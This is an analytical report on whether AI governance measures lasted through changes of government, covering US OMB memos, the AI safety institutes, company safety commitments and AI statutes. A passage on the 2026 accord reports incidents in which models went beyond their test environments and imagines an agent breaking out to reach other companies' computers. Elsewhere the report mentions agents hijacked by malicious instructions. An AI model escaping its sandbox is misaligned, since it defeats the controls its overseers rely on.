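Trump's officials presented the new memos as a break with the past. In the announcement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules. But the administration still needed a way to manage well over a thousand AI systems in agencies with very different jobs. Friedler and Selbst call the memos "intermediate instruments", documents that turn broad principles into steps an official can follow. They argue that any large organization needs documents like these, whatever its politics.

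The continuity also had more ordinary causes. Two statutes required OMB to issue guidance, officials had already drafted a memo and taken public comments on it, and some of the same people were involved. Lynne Parker, who helped announce the Trump memos, had worked on AI policy in the White House during Trump's first term and part of Biden's. Friedler helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and contributed to M-24-10, so she has a stake in its legacy, but anyone can check the comparison against the two texts.

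The chief AI officers are the best evidence that usefulness mattered, because their post survived after Trump revoked the order behind it. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites that order, Order 14110, as the source of the requirement. Trump's OMB could have let the post lapse, but it told agencies to keep or appoint an officer within 60 days and described the job partly as championing AI inside the agency. This is a mild case of conversion, because the officers still oversee risk but now have a stronger mandate to speed up adoption.

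### The inventories

The inventories are older than either memo. They began with Executive Order 13960, a December 2020 Trump order that Biden kept, and Congress required them by law in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022. That requirement lasts only five years, until around the start of 2028. If Congress does not renew the requirement, the inventories will again depend on documents that a president or budget director can withdraw.

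Agencies reported 757 AI uses in 2023 and more than 1,700 by the end of 2024, according to MeriTalk. A later version of the 2024 inventory listed more than 2,000. Friedler and Selbst give a figure of 227 high-impact uses in 2024, but this seems to come from an incomplete early count, because the departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice alone reported 285 in the later version. Some of the growth probably reflects better reporting. Langevin cites a study that found nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish a required inventory even though they were demonstrably using machine learning.

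An inventory also depends on what an agency is willing to admit. In 2024, Veterans Affairs had extensions for almost all of its 145 high-risk uses, but it described the risks of the rest at length. For its suicide-risk model, it warned that doctors might rely too much on the score and that the model's performance was declining. The Justice Department took no extensions and entered "None" under key risks for every system it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and has a record of false alarms. Both departments reported under Biden's memo, so the safeguards worked unevenly even before Trump's OMB revised them.

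### How agencies apply the new memo

M-25-21 requires each agency to publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036, a schedule set by the AI in Government Act. Most of the first plans appeared in September and October 2025. Langevin found that the Department of Homeland Security had an established review process, while the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still working out how to grant a waiver. The government has also lost many of the people who could do this work. About 317,000 federal employees left in 2025, and the administration cut whole technology teams.

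An agency can also weaken M-25-21 by interpreting it narrowly. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI tools that support the evaluation of job applicants probably do not count as high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). The office was also exploring new AI tools for the government's main hiring sites (Robles, *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*, 2026). It reasoned that tools for evaluating applicants support a decision without being its principal basis. That distinction is hard to make. If a program ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications, the program has in effect decided the other 480 cases. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision.

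The memo does not apply to national security systems. Trump signed a separate memo for those systems in June 2026, telling agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### Guidance that regulators withdrew

Regulators' guidance to private companies fared much worse. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website. One document, from 2023, explained how an employer could check a screening program for disparate impact. Under a long-standing rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. A program that passed 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants would fall below that threshold, because 40% is two-thirds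 of 60%.

The Labor Department's guidance on avoiding AI-related discrimination in hiring has also disappeared from government websites, Langevin notes. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, including one on the algorithmic scores that some employers buy to judge workers.

No statute required these agencies to publish guidance on AI, and the new administration rejected the legal theory that the guidance explained. Deleting a web page also takes much less work than rewriting a memo that every agency follows. The underlying law did not change, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Workers can still sue, but they get much less help from the government in enforcing the law, and employers no longer have an official explanation of how to comply.

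### Canada's directive

Canada has governed its own agencies' use of AI through an executive document since 2019. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making under Justin Trudeau and has since revised it. The directive remained in force after Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025. Trudeau's bill to regulate private-sector AI had lapsed two months earlier.

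A department that wants to automate a decision fills in a public questionnaire about the stakes, the people affected and the system's abilities. The answers produce a risk score, which the department can lower by describing precautions it has taken. The score places the system in one of four levels, and higher levels require more outside review, human involvement and explanation. An assistant deputy minister can approve a system at the lower two levels, the head of the department must approve one at the third, and the Treasury Board must approve one at the fourth.

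The directive shows that an executive document can last without a statute behind it, but no other party has yet taken power since it was issued. The American memos have been through a change of party, although they had statutory backing.

### Seeing AI and challenging it

The US memos lost notice and opt-outs but kept inventories. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, see this as part of a general pattern. Their title uses Amartya Sen's terms for formal rules and institutions (*niti*) and what these deliver to people (*nyaya*). They separate duties that make AI visible to the government, such as inventories, from protections that let a person learn about a decision, challenge it and get it corrected. Comparing the United States, Canada and the EU, they conclude that executive duties of visibility came quickly and lasted, administrative protections came quickly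 but were easy to revoke, and protections in statutes came slowly but were durable.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Most of the study concerns North Carolina, where the researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and compared its policies with documents from 18 other states. The international comparison takes up a single paragraph. Congress had also written the American inventories into law, which could explain their survival just as well as the fact that they only make AI visible. Trump's OMB also kept human review and appeal, so it did not revoke every protection for individuals.

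Their distinction between an agency's duty and a person's right is more useful. North Carolina's policy tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency ignores the instruction, only its superiors can act. M-24-10 had the same weakness because its notice requirement was an instruction from the budget office to agencies. When the budget office changed that instruction, the people who had been due notice had no enforceable right to it.

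### Can lasting safeguards become dangerous?

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, questions whether it is always good for review procedures to survive. He imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the leader needs many officials to apply the rules selectively, and some may refuse or talk to the press. If the agency relies on an AI-assisted review process with fixed criteria, the leader's staff can draft an action, see whether it passes, revise it and try again. Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human goals.

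His formal model has three stages:

1. A government sets slow-moving safeguards, such as access controls, separate reviewers and ways to reverse a bad decision.
2. Under pressure to cut costs or delays, institutions choose how widely to use AI-assisted review and how far to standardize it.
3. A successor takes over the system. There is some probability that this successor is an autocrat, who can either break the rules openly or look for harmful actions that pass review.

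The model gives the autocrat's chance of success by the second route as:

chance of success = 1 − exp(−(b + e × x × s))

Here x is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and s is how standardized the review is, from 0 to 1. The term b is the risk without any standardized AI review, and e measures how easily insiders can exploit the system. Stronger safeguards lower both b and e. Because x and s are multiplied, standardization adds more risk when a larger share of decisions goes through review.

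Suppose that in the formula b is 0.1, e is 2 and a country will tolerate at most a 50% chance that an autocrat succeeds this way. If s is 0.5, AI-assisted review can cover about 59% of decisions before the risk exceeds 50%. If s is 1, it can cover only about 30%. Expanding the system tends to raise both s and the share of decisions covered. If human reviewers can examine only a tenth of all cases, an agency that sends half its cases through the AI can pass a fifth of those to a person, but one that sends every case through can pass on only a tenth, so it has to settle more cases by fixed rules.

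More codification (standardized, recorded review) also helps by making open rule-breaking easier to detect. Peterson assumes this benefit shrinks as codification increases. The next table keeps the same values for b and e, sets x at 0.5 and uses invented figures for open abuse.

| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 64% |
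| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 67% | 68% |

Some codification makes the country safer in this example, but full codification leaves it slightly worse off than no codification. In the model, a temporary push for efficiency can also do lasting damage, because later democratic governments will find it too expensive to dismantle the whole system.

### Assumptions and remedies

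The result depends on the model's assumptions. Peterson considers the objection that clearer rules shrink the gray area in which an autocrat can operate. If they shrink it fast enough, more codification may never become harmful. In the model, the successor also works within the inherited procedures, but real successors can often rewrite them, as Trump's OMB did when it replaced M-24-10 within eleven weeks of the inauguration. The danger Peterson describes is therefore greater where the procedures are hard to change, for example because a statute requires them, or where a leader values the appearance of continuity.

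Nobody has tested the model against data, and Peterson does not estimate any of its quantities, so it cannot show whether a real agency is near the threshold. It does make testable predictions. After a change of government, controversial actions that pass official review will be more common in agencies with broad, standardized AI systems, especially where insiders get quick feedback from the review. After a crisis, governments will undo only part of any expansion in AI use.

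Peterson does not recommend giving up records or review. He distinguishes auditability, which helps outsiders see what an agency did, from standardization, which helps insiders predict what will pass. A government can increase auditability while limiting standardization. It can restrict how many versions of a proposal officials may submit, keep the people who evaluate a system separate from those who run it, and make bad decisions quick to reverse.

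By these criteria, M-25-21 has weaknesses. Its independent reviewer cannot have helped develop the system, but still works for the same agency head. Because the memo dropped the notice requirement, harmful decisions also take longer to discover and reverse. Canada's directive has a different weakness, because officials can work out in advance which answers to its questionnaire will lower a system's score.

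## What happened to the AI safety institutes and the companies' voluntary commitments?

Unlike OMB's rules for agencies, the US AI Safety Institute was not backed by statute. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, set it up inside NIST in November 2023, and her successor could have closed it just as easily. The safety promises that AI companies made to Biden's White House had even less protection. Yet the institute still exists, under its third name, and in September 2026 Trump obtained new promises from several of the same companies.

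### The US institute under new names

The institute tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and developed methods for doing so. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before and after release. Later that year the institute published two assessments with its British counterpart, one of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department described the center as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's president welcomed the announcement and called the change a continuation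 of the institute's core mission. The group had reason to stress continuity, because it also wanted Congress to give the center more money and authority. After Trump's order renaming AI, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision of the Commerce Department | The same |
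| Stated purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry with testing, study security risks and assess foreign models |
| Appropriation | Up to $10 million for 2024 | Up to $10 million for 2026 |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google, Microsoft and xAI added |
| Published assessments | Two American models | DeepSeek's models in 2025, but none since officials stopped publication in June 2026 |

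The technical work continued after the first renaming. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In an assessment published the same month, the center found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

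CAISI's position weakened in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down the web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though this does not prove that the agreements ended. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing assessments of models.

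Burns's replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

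The center had little influence on the government's largest decisions about frontier models that year. When the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center appears to have tested a model days before the company took it offline. But Transformer found that presidential advisers and cabinet members settled the matter largely among themselves. Neither federal officials nor companies are legally required to act on the center's results.

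Some research still reaches the public through a private partner. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025, before the first renaming. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either useful or harmful ends. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models and released the findings. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

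The testers' work has been fairly continuous, but its audience has changed. The early institute told the public what it found in American models, while the center now reports mainly to officials and the companies. This partial conversion mostly happened about a year after Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name.

### The attempts to write the center into law

Legislators from both parties have tried since 2024 to authorize the center in law. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act that April to authorize the original institute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in February 2026 with the center's new name and changes to fit Trump's AI Action Plan, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd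 Young, 2026). The bill would have the center develop voluntary standards and tests, and would create shared testing facilities with national laboratories.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued at a House hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency for the same work. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported writing the center into law at the same hearing but wanted it to focus on standards.

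Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Transformer explains that House rules barred the committee from exceeding $20 million.

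The text that Obernolte introduced, House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would protect the center's existence better than its independence:

- The center would test American and foreign frontier systems, but companies would take part voluntarily, and the center could make no rules.
- The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and nothing in the text limits the secretary's power to dismiss one.
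- The director could publish assessments but would not have to, so the bill would not have prevented the halt in June 2026.
- The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy that brings agencies together. That would address the center's exclusion from the decisions about Anthropic's models.
- The whole section would expire five years after enactment.

If Congress passed this text in 2026, the center would lose its statutory basis in 2031, during the next presidency. The committee amended the bill before approving it, so these details may have changed.

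The House does not seem to have voted on the bill by December 6, 2026. In August, the bill's page on Modern Action, a site that explains legislation, still listed the committee vote as the latest action. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Congress could still attach it to a larger bill, as it did with the statute that defines AI.

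In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it borrows the Senate bill's text on the center. The draft would authorize $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and have the center license the auditors of large AI developers. Most Democrats opposed another provision, which would override many state AI laws. The sponsors then split up the draft and in July introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

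### Britain and the international network

The British institute has had more money and fewer interruptions. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it in November 2023 from an existing task force, and Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it after winning power in July 2024. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse of AI but kept its program on models that might escape human control. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

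ABC News puts the American center's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts it at almost a sixth because it includes a federal technology loan spread over two years. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found in their newest models, but none that the American center had found. This is only indirect evidence about the quality of the center's work, because it may have found weaknesses that the companies did not disclose.

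The British institute isn't established by statute either. In late 2024 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make it more independent and turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, but neither change seems to have become law. The institute has lasted because both main parties wanted it and ministers found it useful, but a future government could close it without a vote in Parliament.

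The two institutes belong to a network that ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. The members have run joint tests of how models behave in different languages and as agents. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Canada and South Korea both kept their institutes after changing leaders in 2025. South Korea's has the firmest basis, because the country's AI Basic Act provides for it.

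### Three rounds of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the next year. The companies said the commitments would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments were not an order that Trump could revoke, and he never formally released the companies from them.

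The second set of commitments came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments obtained them from 16 companies in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The text repeats the White House list almost word for word and adds new duties, most importantly to publish a safety framework. A change of US president could not affect this set, because the companies had also made these promises to other governments.

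Trump and the heads of six companies signed the third set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House now lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, are not among the signatories.

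| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Before major releases | Throughout a model's life | During training and use |
| Named dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying, bias and others | Severe risks that each company defines | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended access to computer systems |
| Outside checks | Testing by independent experts | Outside evaluators where appropriate | An independent auditor or evaluator of the company's controls |
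| Oversight inside the company | Not specified | Assigned roles and resources | A team to check the controls and an independent board committee |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | Not among the listed controls |
| Labels for AI-made sound and images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public information | Reports on abilities and limits | The same, plus a safety framework | A roadmap for controls, added in December |
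| Promise to stop if the risk is too high | No | Yes | No |

The accord revives the main idea of the 2023 commitments, that companies should test whether their most capable models can help with weapons and cyberattacks and let outsiders check the results. It drops the commitments on bias and labeling, which fits the administration's objections to NIST's framework. It also omits the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below a set level.

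The accord's new part resembles the way listed companies check their accounts. Managers run the controls, an internal team tests them, an outside auditor tests them again, and a committee of directors receives the reports. Under the accord, if an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and reaches another company's computers, the developer's controls should detect this, the internal team should find out why the controls failed to prevent it, the auditor should check the repair, and the board committee should make sure the company completes it. Mascellino links this part to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which models had gone beyond their test environments.

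The accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met Trump's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They made a weaker promise about the board committees, which they "will aim" to convene by January 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

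Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, though it says that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. In November ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. A separate federal framework for testing frontier models is even harder for outsiders to judge because the White House finalized it in August 2026 without releasing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.

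### How the published safety framework became law

A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding when a model has become too dangerous for its existing precautions. It typically names a dangerous ability, describes the tests for it and lists the protections the company must have before it continues. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company might have to block requests for such help more strictly and protect the model's weights better against theft.

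Companies wrote the first of these plans themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, based on an idea from a group of outside model testers now called METR. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. In the Seoul commitments, companies jointly promised to publish such plans by February 2025.

The EU and several US states then built on the practice of writing safety frameworks, which three companies had begun. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only in some cases. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers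 to publish their frameworks and follow them. New York and Illinois adopted similar duties. California's requirement was already in effect when Trump's White House returned to voluntary promises in 2026.

Companies can still weaken their frameworks even though California has made them mandatory. The law can hold a company to its current framework, which must cover subjects such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. But the company decides where to set each threshold, and it can revise the framework if it publishes the change with a reason. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training whenever its protections fell short.

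### Did the companies keep their promises?

The most detailed evidence on the 2023 commitments comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 scored zero. A company may protect its weights well without describing how, so these scores measure disclosure more reliably than conduct.

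The record on the Seoul commitments is also mixed. By late 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed. xAI released only a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it had honored them.

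Anthropic offers the clearest case of a framework changing what a company did. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections its policy required. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the required security standard to exclude some threats from insiders.

Government testers gained more access during 2024. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading companies had not let the British institute test their models before release, despite the promises at Sunak's summit the previous November. By the end of that year, both institutes had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The companies may have complied because they found the free expert testing useful, so their cooperation does not show that they would accept an unwelcome result. None of the three sets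 of commitments gives a government the power to block a release.

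## Have AI statutes outlasted the governments that passed them?

Unlike the companies' promises to the White House, a statute stays binding until a legislature changes it. None of the new governments in the five handovers has repealed an AI statute it inherited, though only the United States and South Korea had major ones when power changed hands. But several AI laws lost much of their force while the governments that passed them were still in office.

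A law can lose its effect without being repealed. A legislature can postpone or reduce the law's requirements, and officials can decline to enforce them. In a federal system, the national government can also override a state law, which American lawyers call preemption. The state law's text then remains in place, but courts will not apply it.

### Laws that held

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 has lasted longest. The House overrode Trump's veto of the defense bill that contained it by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate by 81 to 13. The act has since survived two changes of party in the White House. It defined AI, directed NIST to develop its risk framework, set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, and authorized a network of research institutes. It requires nothing of AI companies, so they have had no reason to seek its repeal.

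Parts of the act expire automatically. The act authorizes spending only through fiscal year 2025, although Congress can keep funding the same programs after that. The initiative expires at the start of 2031, ten years after enactment.

The executive branch can be slow to carry out a law even when nobody opposes it. A related statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020, gave OMB until September 2021 (270 days) to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, but OMB did not issue it until March 2024. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that found public evidence that agencies had met fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have done some of the remaining work without publishing it.

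South Korea's AI Basic Act is a better test, because it does place duties on companies. The National Assembly passed it on December 26, 2024, by 260 votes to one with three abstentions. President Yoon had declared martial law three weeks earlier and had already been impeached by the Assembly. According to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026), the ruling and opposition parties had agreed on the bill. The act took effect on schedule on January 22, 2026, more than seven months after Lee Jae-myung became president.

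Lee had little reason to undo the law, because his Democratic Party held a majority in the Assembly in 2024 and had voted for it. The penalties are also small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). Companies can be fined for failing to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or lending. They can also be fined for failing to appoint a required domestic representative or for defying a corrective order (Cooley, 2026).

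Korean officials will generally defer even these fines, along with investigations, for at least a year from the act's start, except in exceptional cases, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. The act has survived in text, but it won't be clear until 2027 at the earliest whether companies obey it once officials stop deferring fines.

Lee's government has so far built on the act. On December 30, 2025, three weeks before the act took effect, the Assembly approved revisions that gave a legal basis to the presidential council that coordinates AI policy (BABL AI, *South Korea’s Revised AI Basic Act to Take Effect January 22*). Further amendments on July 21, 2026 required public agencies to give AI products priority consideration and the government to support people at a disadvantage in using AI (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년*, 2026). In November the council decided to amend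 the act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defense and security, which the act does not cover (Kim, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, 2026).

The act's vagueness may be a bigger problem than its politics. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, argued at an event in Seoul that month that it was unclear which companies had which duties. Kim (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* that critics also see no adequate way to assign responsibility and compensate victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

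### Laws that legislators postponed or cut back

The EU's AI Act passed the European Parliament in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. It entered into force that August, but its rules take effect in stages. The bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026.

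In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until the supporting technical standards were ready, with a final deadline that would apply even if they weren't. Parliament and the member states settled on fixed dates instead. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

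No single change of government caused the delay. The European elections of June 2024 moved Parliament to the right, and both European companies and the Trump administration pressed for lighter rules. But Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. The standards were late regardless of who was in charge, and many member states had missed their own deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the act.

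The delay will have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to comply only if its developer later significantly changes its design. Companies therefore get 16 more months to release systems that may never have to meet the requirements, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

Colorado's AI Act fared worse. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the start date to June 30, 2026.

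In May 2026, legislators replaced the original act before it had applied to anyone. The new law drops the general duty of care and the requirement that companies write impact assessments, but keeps narrower protections for individuals. A company must tell people when it uses an automated system in an important decision about them and explain an unfavorable result. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. These duties begin on January 1, 2027.

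Polis signed the original act, the postponement and the replacement, and Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature throughout. Pressure to change the law came largely from companies that would have had to comply and from Washington, where a presidential order had singled it out five months before legislators replaced it. Federal officials kept attacking the law after the state repealed it. A federal proposal from July 2026 named Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

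### State laws and Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order that singled out Colorado, Executive Order 14365, on December 11, 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs federal agencies to oppose state AI laws until Congress passes that standard. It matters most for the three state laws on frontier models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it legally protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

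The order did not stop states from legislating. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months later. But Hochul negotiated changes that weakened the RAISE Act, cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removing a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

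Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the text of the order, which uses several kinds of pressure:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- **Broadband money.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a $42 billion program for extending internet access, specifically the money not needed for building networks.
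- **Other grants.** Agencies had to consider whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or not enforcing them while it receives the money.
- **Federal rules.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to begin considering a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

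None of this repeals a state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and valid federal regulations override state law, but a president's opinion of a state law does not. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group is right about the president, but agencies can override state law on subjects Congress has given them power to regulate. The dispute is over whether Congress gave the FCC or the FTC that power over AI models, and no statute plainly grants it.

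The FTC's theory also fits the frontier laws poorly, because those laws require developers to publish plans and report incidents, not to change what a model tells its users. The FCC's disclosure standard would affect these laws much more directly.

The order's legal case rests partly on the argument that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate business beyond the state's borders. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The order's other constitutional argument, that a state may not force companies to disclose certain information, threatens disclosure laws more. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content, finding that those parts probably violated the First Amendment. SB 53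 may be easier to defend because a report on a security failure is more factual than a report on what a company considers hate speech.

The Justice Department has joined at least one lawsuit over a state AI law. In August 2026 it backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images of real people, while a federal judge considered whether to suspend the ban (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI from the legislation that the White House was to propose to Congress, but not from lawsuits.

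An analysis published by JD Supra calls the result "managed conflict". States keep their authority in theory, federal agencies argue that existing law is enough, and companies have to follow the state laws in the meantime. The next president can revoke the executive order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

### Preemption in Congress

Only Congress could settle the matter for longer, and it has considered two ways to restrict the states. Preemption replaces state rules with federal ones, while a moratorium suspends the states' authority for a set period and need not put anything in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025).

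| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Passed the House 215 to 214, removed by the Senate 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defense bill | Left out |
| June 2026 | Three-year bar in the draft Great American AI Act | Sponsors split up the draft |
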